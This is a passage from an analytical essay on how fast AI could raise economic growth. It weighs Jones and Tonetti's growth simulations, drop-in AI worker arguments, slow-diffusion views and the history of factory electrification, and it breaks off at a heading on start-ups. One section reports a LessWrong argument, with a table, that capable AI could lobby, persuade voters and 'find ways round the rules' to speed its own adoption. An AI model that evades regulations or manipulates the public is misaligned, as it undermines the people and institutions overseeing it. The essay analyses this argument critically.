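One simulation continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the March 2026 version, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant 2 percent. Cowen is more optimistic and expects the extra half a percentage point much sooner. Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth, reaching 2.6 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

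In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth in the March version passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Jones's May slides raise those figures to 7.3 and 13 percent. In the March version, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income cannot be infinite, so some limit missing from the model, such as energy or land, would have slowed growth by then.

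The date should also be treated with caution, because the fast simulation starts in about 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, roughly double the actual US rate. It makes more sense to read the result as a growth explosion about forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers.

Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, never do the last few percent of tasks, or come ever closer to doing everything. In the slow simulation, where past patterns continue, growth is almost the same under all three for the next 75 years. Eventually it explodes if machines do everything, but sinks towards half a percent if people must always do some essential tasks. Whether AI will ever do the last human job therefore makes little difference to growth this century in the slow simulation, but it matters by the 2050s in the fast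 one.

The strength of the feedback loop determines what happens if machines come ever closer to doing everything. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ. When Φ is above one, growth explodes. When it is below one, growth settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where *n* is the growth rate of the population. In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95 and *n* is 1 percent, so the long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year. The model that economists cite for slow growth therefore ends up close to Besiroglu's 20 percent, although it takes more than a century to get there. Jones draws the general conclusion that the large gains must wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

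### Is history a good guide to AI?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, wrote of an earlier version of the paper that most of its model would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. In particular, new ideas in the model improve machines at every task together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold up everything else. Jones's account of weak links supports this objection. He says that scarce tasks earn high returns, so a company that automated one could expect to make a great deal of money. But research spending does not shorten a legally required approval, so the objection applies best to tasks that are technically hard.

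Coey also questions the assumption that AI would leave the research process unchanged. In the model, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the number of new ideas from a given research budget to a quarter. If AI changed the process so that doubling the stock would only halve that number, with everything else in the slow simulation unchanged, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Nobody knows whether AI will do this. Coey says the evidence so far is anecdotal, and he has suggested changes to the model but has not built a new one.

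He also proposes treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Having more of them would help only where they could do the scarce work.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, accepts more of the model but disputes the pace of automation. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's faster scenario, and thinks the disagreement is almost entirely about when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this around the end of this decade. Human tasks would then stop being the weak links, and their elasticity would no longer matter.

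The post is right that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely show a recent change in what AI can do. Its argument about physical work is weaker. Its main evidence is METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and it asserts without support that the trend extends from cognitive tasks to physical ones. By contrast, Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since a US government competition in 2005.

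Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as caring for dementia patients or rewiring old buildings. Bayesian Investor replies that AI might not take over dementia care, but that Elon Musk's companies do not need dementia care to expand. That may be true of factories, but GDP also includes care. If cars and rockets became nearly free, care would make up a larger share of spending, and measured growth would slow for the reason Baumol gave.

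In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. A new model that does better on tests is therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

### Does every task have to be done?

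The model has a fixed set of essential tasks, which machines can take over but no firm can do without. People who expect growth to come from new business models reject this assumption. For example, video rental shops needed someone to reshelve returned tapes, but streaming services have no tapes, so they eliminated the task without automating it.

Jones and Tonetti also consider what this assumption implies when new tasks appear. If every task is essential, adding one can reduce output because it can hold up the rest. They therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and let firms invent new procedures for them. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, at first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the equations, a better procedure makes people or machines more productive at the task. Jones and Tonetti also explored a version in which new products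 bring new tasks, but found it much more complicated, with many of the same predictions, and left it for future research.

The model can reasonably account for the video shop if the task is "get a film to the viewer". Streaming is then a new procedure for that task, and reshelving was only a step in the old one. If tasks are defined this broadly, most redesigned businesses fit into the model. That leaves a disagreement about how quickly better procedures will arrive. The simulations base that pace on the past, while believers in new business models expect AI to make it much faster.

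The historical data contain little information about dropped tasks, however. For the car industry, Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that firms did in 1950 and still do today, so the list leaves out anything that car makers dropped in between.

The gains from dropping such tasks would have to appear elsewhere in their accounts, most naturally in a remainder that also includes better products and people getting better at their work. For private business since 1950, they estimate that this remainder contributed at most −0.1 percent a year to productivity growth, which suggests that dropping tasks has mattered little. But the estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's figures. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the remainder could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, out of total productivity growth of 1.2 percent. The estimates therefore leave open whether reorganisation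 accounts for much or very little of the growth since 1950.

The model gives a reason to expect more attempts to drop tasks as automation spreads. In the formula, dropping a task has the same effect as making it free. At an elasticity of 0.5, dropping tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy today would raise output by about 5 percent. If machines already did 90 percent of the economy's original work for free, dropping those same tasks would double output, because they would be half of the work that still needed people.

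A firm can drop a task, such as writing handoff documents, only if neither its customers nor the law requires it. A care company can't stop sending someone to sit with a frightened parent at night, because that is what the family is paying for.

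## Could capable enough AI fit into existing firms without any redesign?

A firm would not have to drop tasks or redesign its work if an AI system could take over each job as it stands. Forecasters call such a system a *drop-in remote worker*. Like a new employee working from home, it would start by reading the company's files, watching colleagues and asking them questions. It would then do the job with the same software, deadlines and boss.

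Bottlenecks inside a firm matter much less if the firm can copy the worker at the slowest step. In the three-worker firm, when the faster programmer produces more than the tester can check, the firm could add four more AI testers, plus four more AI analysts to keep the programmer supplied with work. This would clear the queue and let the firm release five items a day, with the work still passing through the same three stages.

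Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the idea in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was smart enough for much of many people's jobs but was like a new hire five minutes after arriving. It would need to absorb a company's context, work on a problem for weeks instead of minutes, and use a computer as people do. He expected AI to do all this, and nearly any remote job, by 2027, though he acknowledged large error bars. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks and at using computers. The argument is now mostly about whether they can learn a particular job in a particular company.

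### Why have firms not hired AI this way already?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks large companies have been slow to transform their work because the drop-in AI worker does not exist yet, not because their managers are stodgy (Patel, 2025, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*). He spent over a hundred hours trying to get AI models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who began at that level would improve with practice, but the models picked up his preferences during a session and lost them when it ended.

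Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one, who has never played and couldn't learn from any set of notes. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

If an AI can't learn on the job, someone has to adapt it to the work or the work to it. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every working day involves a hundred such judgements, so building a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved.

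Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimated these costs for image recognition, an older branch of AI. In its example, a bakery uses about $14,000 worth of its five bakers' time a year to check ingredients by eye, far less than a custom system would cost. Across the American economy, only 23 percent of such visual work, measured by pay, was worth automating. If suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, the share could reach 88 percent. The estimates predate today's general-purpose models, but they suggest how much work might be worth automating with an AI worker that needed no customising.

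Patel calls the slow-diffusion argument a "cope", an excuse for what the models cannot do. Firms hire people all the time, even though newcomers take months to train and it is hard to tell in advance who will be good. An AI system with human abilities could read a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a firm that found a good one could copy it. He borrows a question from Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI, who asks how skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once if new technologies always take decades to do so.

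The comparison to immigrants works well for a programmer or a video editor. It is weaker for a doctor, who often has to requalify before practising in a new country. Immigrants also arrive in a system built for people, where an employer can call a former boss and a court can hold an employee responsible. Firms would need some equivalent of these checks for AI.

Patel also notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He thinks firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work, but they were spending a tiny fraction of that. Such low spending is good evidence that few firms were using AI as staff, but it does not explain why. A firm that had failed to find a use for a capable model would spend just as little. Competition could also keep the price of AI far below the wages it replaced, and Patel expects competition to stay fierce. A reader of the Dwarkesh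 Podcast website added that sensible people who expect human-level AI soon do not claim it is already here, so low adoption today does not refute them.

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December he wrote that this might take another five to ten years. He expects developers to release weak versions first, so firms would have some warning.

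### Could AI remove the obstacles to its own adoption?

A LessWrong contributor argues more boldly that sufficiently capable AI could itself overcome most obstacles to adoption. Skilled people can already do this. Consultants rebuild a client's processes, good salespeople win over cautious buyers, and lobbyists change rules. Such people are scarce and expensive, but AI would make their work plentiful, and AI companies would have a strong reason to use it to sell more AI. The contributor has in mind an AI that is at least as good as the best human scientists and works under its owners' control.

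Parts of this argument follow from how the contributor defines the AI, while others are predictions about how people and institutions would respond.

| Friction | What the AI would do | True by definition | Still a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for experiments | Choose the few trials worth running | It chooses as well as a top scientist | A few trials are enough, and they finish quickly |
| Integration | Shadow staff, question them and offer a free month's trial | It learns as fast as a star recruit | Staff will help to train their replacement |
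| Distrust | Understand and answer each buyer's worries | It reads people as well as a top salesperson | Buyers will believe a seller they know to be an AI |
| Regulation | Lobby, persuade voters and find ways round the rules | It argues as well as a top lobbyist | Opponents with AI of their own will lose |

Relying on trust is less risky than it seems, because the contributor relies on competition as well as charm. Once some firms adopt AI and undercut the rest, the others will face pressure to adopt it too, however they feel about it. But this requires the early adopters to visibly succeed first.

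The bet on regulation looks riskier. The contributor cites Uber, which broke local laws as it expanded and had loyal customers by the time politicians could respond. But Uber could start without anyone's permission, whereas a drug company selling an unapproved medicine would soon find that pharmacies refuse to stock it.

The contributor also expects AI to deploy quickly because transistors are over a million times faster than neurons and because millions of copies can share what each has learned. Those advantages would speed up the AI's own thinking and training, but they wouldn't shorten a free one-month trial or the board's wait for the next quarter's results.

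The definition means that most evidence cannot count against the argument. If an AI system needed six months of integration work, the contributor could reply that it did not yet meet the definition. We can still test whether an AI that does meet it arrives before firms have reorganised around weaker ones.

A commenter on the essay expects weaker AI to come first, and imagines AI a year later with the same uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses as today's. In this scenario, fitting AI into a company's processes takes a lot of work, but it is fast and cheap enough at many tasks that large companies and new ones do the work. The holdouts are mostly small, old businesses, such as neighbourhood restaurants. Sales teams use AI for first contact and people to close the deal. Cheaper paperwork makes some projects profitable for the first time, and it also helps firms drag out legal disputes while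 they operate in grey areas. Much of the economy has already adapted by the time the more complete AI appears.

The contributor thought this was too optimistic about the near term but agreed that, even before the complete AI arrived, frictions might start to disappear faster than society could cope with.

Aschenbrenner had made the same concession in 2024 and drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. He expected intermediate models to need a lot of tedious work on workflows and infrastructure, but thought drop-in workers might arrive before firms had finished it. Much of the economic value would then come in a sudden jump, which he called a "sonic boom". A manager who believes him has a reason to put off that work, and the delay would make the jump larger.

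Aschenbrenner's version is more likely if AI improves in sudden leaps, because firms would have little time with the intermediate models. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR that models can go from almost never to almost always succeeding at a kind of task within a few years. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) cites preliminary results from an MIT working paper that suggest steadier improvement across many real work tasks. Steady improvement makes the commenter's version more likely, but even a few years is short compared with the time large companies can take to replace an accounting system.

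### Do organisations change more slowly than models improve?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that AI methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the sequence in four steps, ending with changes to firms' processes and structures and to laws and norms.

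Narayanan told the publisher O'Reilly in an interview that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and how fast organisations can find new business models. He therefore agrees with the LessWrong respondent of March 2025 that new business models matter, but expects them to take far longer to develop.

The forecast could hold even if AI keeps improving. In a September 2025 guide to their argument in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that better capabilities would not overcome the barriers to diffusion. They gave the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. Better equipment has long existed, so a more capable model would not obviously help.

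Narayanan took this further in a keynote to AI researchers, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that today's AI would transform the economy within a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving. This is almost the opposite of Patel's view that most white-collar jobs would survive if AI didn't get better at learning. Patel was judging the models of mid-2025 and Narayanan those of a year later, but their disagreement is too large for a year of progress to explain much of it.

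Narayanan's list of barriers fits Patel's view better than Narayanan allows. He lists unreliable models, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation, and says that none of these will be solved in the lab. But reliability depends partly on the model, and a worker who learns by shadowing and asking questions would pick up unwritten knowledge. If AI could learn the way Patel describes, regulation would be the only barrier on the list that clearly remained.

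Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that a lab cannot perfect such a worker in isolation. As Second Thoughts describes their view, AI advances through feedback between research and real-world use. Patel agrees that AI will learn mostly from doing jobs. If so, slow adoption would also slow learning. But Patel thinks the first thousand AI consultants would learn far more than the next thousand. A few willing clients might therefore be enough to train a system that could then work for everyone else.

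Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if the trend breaks in the future, for instance if AI systems become able to improve themselves. They also describe the thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction, so some of the slowness they forecast is something they hope people will choose. Narayanan considers a world in which AI systems own and run companies dystopian even if the systems behave as intended, and he wants policy to prevent it.

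### What does AI deployment look like now?

Tawil reports two tests that show how far AI was from being a drop-in worker in early 2026. In OpenAI's GDPval, expert judges compared AI and human work on 220 professional tasks drawn from a larger set that took people seven hours on average. They rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than the human work 83 percent of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that would take a person several days. As of March 2026, the best system, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 4.17 percent of them to a human standard.

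The second result supports Patel. A freelance client has already decided to send the work to an outsider, written instructions and agreed on a price. The client has no committee to persuade or department to reorganise, yet the AI failed at almost every project. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is better evidence of why firms were not hiring AI in early 2026 than of what they could do with it now.

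The evidence on reliability supports the same conclusion. Narayanan's team tested models released by three leading developers over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan explains the difference with an agent that is 70 percent accurate. If it always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, a firm can hand those over without checking the results, but if it may fail at any task, someone has to check them all. Patel's point about copying a proven worker is also weaker when failures are unpredictable, because a copy might fail today at a task it did well yesterday.

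Capable AI can also go unused. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the low use at first, but a change to the product fixed it without users having to learn anything. Few obstacles to using AI inside a company are as simple as having to pick a model from a menu.

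AI developers have also begun to do installation work themselves. OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineers help customers fit its models into their operations. For the farm machinery maker John Deere, they worked directly with farmers on a system that gives personalised advice about applying pesticide. OpenAI would have little reason to provide this help if it could sell a drop-in worker. The practice is strong evidence that companies still needed help deploying AI in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later models, since Aschenbrenner also predicted heavy integration work before the drop-in worker arrived.

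The engineer-hours needed for each new customer would be more informative. If they fall sharply as models improve, AI is taking over its own installation. If developers need to hire engineers about as fast as they sign up customers, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about what limits adoption. Without that figure, the tests support Patel's explanation of why AI could not simply take over skilled remote jobs, but the hiring of engineers supports his opponents' view of how much work it takes to use the AI that exists.

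### Would fitting in be enough?

Narayanan's main historical argument against the drop-in worker is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left the rest of the factory alone, which did not work as well as they had hoped. The large gains came after they rearranged the factory around electric power, a change that by his account took forty years. A new technology can therefore fit into an old process and still achieve little. The example is weaker evidence that AI would need as long, because an electric motor could not do the foreman's job or suggest a better layout.

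Even AI that worked as a perfect drop-in remote worker might not produce explosive growth. If remote jobs are roughly the third of the economy that Jones and Tonetti count as cognitive work, their preferred elasticity implies a one-off output gain of 19 to 48 percent, depending on how easily people move into other jobs. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2 to 4 percentage points a year, raising American growth to between 4 and 6 percent. This would be a historic takeoff, but well short of Besiroglu's 20 percent.

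Aschenbrenner would reject the assumption that the rest of the economy stays as it is. He expected robotics to take longer than automating office work. But he also expected millions of automated researchers to make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less, and then to solve the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. On that view, the most important drop-in workers are the ones AI developers use for their own research.

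## How long did firms take to reorganise around earlier technologies?

The forty years Narayanan gives for the electric factory are a standard example in arguments that AI will change the economy slowly. Economists usually take the example from Paul David, an economic historian who wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) noted that electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines around 1900, some two decades after Edison opened his first power station. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. David thought computers in 1990 were at a similar stage.

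### From one shaft to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, all the machines in a room could stop.

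Owners first put an electric motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. In the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up at most about 3 percent of the cost of the product, so total costs fell by less than 1 percent.

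The larger gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, and cranes could move heavy parts through the space the shafts and belts had filled. A firm could also extend its building without rehanging the shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Those manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so the average gain may well have been smaller.

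Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came. The two productivity columns below set the level of 1899 at 100.

| Year | Motors' share of machine-driving capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electric motors had taken over half of the work of driving factory machines by 1919, but output per hour had grown by only about 1.2 percent a year. In the next decade it grew by 5.6 percent a year, as giving each machine its own motor became the most common arrangement. This fits the view that the gains come when firms reorganise around a technology.

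But electricity was not the only cause. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a cause common to all of manufacturing. They name two such causes, electrification and the end of mass immigration from Europe. The end of immigration helped make an hour of industrial labour 50 to 70 percent more expensive in real terms than a decade earlier. Employers kept their workers longer and became choosier about whom they hired. Ford's assembly-line methods also spread in these years.

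The surge was also much smaller outside the factories. Output relative to labour and capital rose by 76 percent over the decade in manufacturing, but by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole. A similar economy-wide gain from AI would fall far short of explosive growth.

### Did new firms lead?

New *plants* were the first to reorganise around electric motors. Devine writes that few manufacturers would scrap equipment that still worked, whereas the designers of a new plant could plan it around motors from the start. David and Wright also give the cost of replacing still usable plants as a main reason for the slow change before the 1920s. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its long shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

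But a new plant can belong to an old company. The Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut switched to individual motors mainly because the old shafts made it hard to expand. The Baldwin Locomotive Works also switched, and its superintendent said he would have done so even if the motors had used several times as much power. Small manufacturers who had rented a share of a landlord's shaft could buy electricity for the first time when they built their own premises, and some utilities got most of their growth from such customers. Devine does not say how much of the gain came from new companies, so the history is stronger evidence for the importance of redesign than for the importance of start-ups.

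*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) compares individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Damron links the delays in adoption to power transmission and financial markets, which suggests that many factories electrified late because they lacked access to power lines or loans.

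Reorganisation accounts for only part of the forty years. In the early 1890s steam was still cheaper than electricity for plants that needed a lot of power, and utilities' prices did not fall substantially until about 1914 to 1917. Machine-tool makers also had to redesign their tools for motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. David, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, adds that the new approach needed experienced factory architects and electrical engineers. In 1905 Detroit Edison tried to get round the shortage of such experts by lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering for free, much as OpenAI now sends engineers to its customers.

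Productivity took off about forty years after the first power station opened, but only about five years after utilities began to sell cheap power.

### Why might productivity fall first?

Reorganising lowers a firm's output before raising it. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a day. It takes ten workers off production for a year to design a new process, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, because statisticians still count all 100 workers but don't count the new process as output, although it may be worth more than the lost units. The next year, all 100 workers use the new process and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity is now overstated, because statisticians don't count the process as an input either.

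The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and rise the *productivity J-curve*. They found evidence of it among listed American companies that invested in software and research.

The J-curve is another reason not to read too much into the lack of gains that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. But a technology that never produces gains also has costs at the start, so an early dip is evidence of a later rise only if firms that started earlier are already recovering.

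### The dip in American factories

McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to make that comparison in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They used a 2021 survey of plant managers, which had a 68 percent response rate, and separate records on about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. The survey asked about AI in tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and about 23 percent of plants used some. The data predate ChatGPT, and the AI they cover learned to predict demand or spot faulty parts but could not write a report or do an office job.

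Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower productivity, after controlling for size, equipment, management and many other factors. A second method, which compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not, estimated a loss of about 44 percent. It assumed that this barrier affected productivity only through AI use. McElheran and colleagues say the larger figure applies to plants whose decision to use AI depended on expertise, not to typical users. Even for those plants, the size of the estimate deserves little weight, because plants that did not report the barrier used only about 8 percent more AI, and the calculation would greatly magnify any other difference between the two groups.

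The losses were more than a quirk of accounting. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

Among surviving firms, early adopters later grew faster. Greater AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years in which the sector shrank by 1.5 percent. At younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker. Counting only survivors makes adoption look more beneficial than it was. The data also do not record when each firm started using AI, so the length of the dip is unknown.

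Older plants suffered much of the early loss. About half of that loss was associated with their dropping management practices that had worked, such as regular reviews of performance figures and set procedures for tracing faults to their causes. McElheran and colleagues give the example of a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the line. Young plants have less of this accumulated knowledge to lose. Young firms that aimed to grow did particularly well.

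This is some of the best evidence that new firms have an advantage. It also suggests that an old firm might reduce its disadvantage by keeping the whiteboards when it installs AI. Large companies also had an advantage, because plants that used no AI were about 40 percent more productive if other plants in the same company used it. A start-up with a single plant could not get this benefit. The 40 percent estimate comes from the same kind of method as the 44 percent loss and should be read with the same caution.

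### Was television really like this?

Early television drama borrowed from the theatre, as the LessWrong respondent's comparison assumes, but it was more often broadcast live than filmed. The BBC broadcast a complete play from a London theatre in 1938. From 1947 *Kraft Television Theatre* put on plays live in an American studio. The makers of *I Love Lucy*, which began in 1951, shot it on film with three cameras, so they could edit each episode and sell it again. By about 1960 filmed series had largely replaced live drama in American evening schedules.

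That took a little over a decade, much less time than factories took to reorganise around electricity. But *I Love Lucy* still had a stage set and a studio audience, so it is hard to say when television stopped being theatre. New firms did not replace the old ones either. A new studio, Desilu, made the programme, but CBS, which had built its business in radio, broadcast it.

The comparison supports the claim that people first use a new medium to imitate an old one, but not the respondent's further claim that the gains come from cutting out human delays, inputs and oversight. Filmed television needed camera crews and editors, and viewers waited longer to see the performance than when it was live.

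### Do old technologies predict the speed of AI?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* on Overcoming Bias (GPT here means "general-purpose technology") that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise and invest around them. He expects the same of AI and says he does not need to follow the technical details to see it.

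Like Cowen, Jason Crawford expects modest gains from AI in the next few years (Roots of Progress, 2024). Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but factories did not use engines widely for more than fifty years, and farmers still ploughed with horses two centuries after his invention. Railways increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried goods from the station. Crawford expects a larger change eventually, and he thinks sustained double-digit growth is "not-crazy".

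Crawford also observes that each great transition was faster than the last. Computers fit that pattern, with about 25 years between the first memory chips and the productivity boom of the 1990s. Three or four cases are too few to predict a date for AI, but they are a reason not to treat forty years as the normal delay.

Steam took a long time to spread partly because early engines were too heavy, wasteful and jerky for most uses. Crawford compared them with the AI of 2024, which had little memory and could barely plan. In the two years since, developers have greatly improved AI's ability to do long tasks. A forecaster who ignores technical details, as Hanson recommends, would miss that AI has improved faster than steam engines did.

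Hanson quotes the opposite view from Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to have effects sooner because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that getting economic value from AI takes far more than easy access. Both points are sound, and they concern different sources of delay.

| What delayed the electric factory | Would it delay AI? |
|---|---|
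| Old plants still worked, so owners kept them | Less in office work, where AI needs no new building, though old software can be just as hard to replace |
| Cheap power took decades to arrive | Less, since firms can already buy AI online, though its suppliers need data centres and electricity |
| Makers had to redesign their machines | Less if AI can use software made for people |
| Few engineers could design the new kind of factory | Less if AI can help with the redesign and copy a good one to other firms |

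The last row matters most for the argument that AI could speed its own adoption, since experienced factory architects could work on only a few buildings at a time. But a copied design helps only to the extent that firms work in similar ways. The older plants in the Census study lost practices that had developed on their own factory floors, and an AI consultant would have to learn a firm's own practices before it could tell a manager which to keep.

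## What do firms gain by redesigning work around AI?

An office that reorganises around AI mostly changes the boundaries between jobs: who does which steps, where one person hands work to another, and where someone checks it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how a firm would choose those boundaries.

### When does a better model change the jobs?

Demirer, Horton and colleagues model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to an AI system and check the result. The AI can also run several neighbouring steps in a row, which they call a *chain*, so that a person checks only the last one. For example, a data scientist might ask for a report, and the AI would fetch the data, analyse them and draft the text before she read anything.

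The old boundaries between jobs reflect a tradeoff between handoff time and wages. Handing work to a colleague takes time, so firms have a reason to give one person many steps. But they must pay that person for every skill the job requires, even during the hours she spends on simple work, which is a reason to split the job up.

A chain changes this trade-off because one check covers all its steps. The AI may therefore take over a step that a person would do better, if leaving it to the person would break the chain and add another check. But every added step is another chance for the AI to fail.

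In one of the paper's examples, producing a unit of output takes two steps. An expert paid 5 an hour does the first step in one hour, then spends another hour handing the work over. A colleague paid 2 an hour does the second step in four hours. Each unit therefore costs 5 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 18.

Let *q* be the chance that the AI succeeds at a task of standard difficulty. The colleague's step has that difficulty, and each attempt takes her an hour to supervise, so the step costs 2/q on average. The expert's step is much harder for the AI, which succeeds with probability q⁶, and supervising it would take the expert as long as doing the work. If the two jobs stay separate, the total cost is 10 + 2/q. If the AI runs both steps and the colleague checks only the final result, the firm needs no expert or handoff, and the total cost is 2/q⁷.

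| AI quality (q) | Cost with two jobs | Cost with one job and a chain | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14.0 | 256 | Two jobs |
| 0.76 | 12.6 | 13.7 | Two jobs |
| 0.78 | 12.6 | 11.4 | One job |
| 0.90 | 12.2 | 4.2 | One job |
| 1.00 | 12.0 | 2.0 | One job |

When AI quality rises from 0.76 to 0.78, a firm that keeps both jobs saves about half a percent, while a firm that can redesign them stops employing the expert and saves about 10 percent. With perfect AI, the old design costs six times as much as the new one.

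In the paper, the short run is the period when jobs, skills and wages are fixed, and the long run is the period when firms can change all of them. The short run corresponds closely to substitution and the long run to reorganisation. The example also suggests that a firm could gain almost nothing from several generations of better models and then a great deal from the next, so small gains today are weak evidence about later gains.

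The chain in the example becomes worthwhile while the AI still fails more than four times out of five, because the colleague always notices a failure and loses only an hour on each failed attempt. In practice, she might be unable to tell whether the AI got the expert's step wrong. If only the expert could judge the result, and each attempt still took an hour, the redesign would not be worthwhile until quality reached about 0.88.

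The time AI saves also depends on the order of a job's steps. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take five hours by hand, and AI can do five of them perfectly, with one hour of supervision for each uninterrupted run of AI steps. The job falls from 50 hours to 30 if the AI steps alternate with the steps done by hand, and to 26 if the AI steps come together. The steps AI can do come together in preparing a lecture, but not in tutoring, where the tutor constantly has to switch back to a confused student.

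To test these ideas, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined a list of tasks in 872 American occupations with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. They asked an OpenAI model to put each occupation's tasks in order. AI use clustered in neighbouring tasks more than it would by chance, and in occupations where the AI-suitable tasks were scattered, people used AI for fewer of those tasks.

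But the average run was only 1.45 tasks long, so at least 55 percent of the runs were a single task. The true average may be higher, because the researchers treated tasks with undisclosed data as manual. Even so, most of the AI use in these records looks like help with separate tasks. The test also measured only where people use AI, not whether firms gained by redesigning jobs.

### An experiment with 515 start-ups

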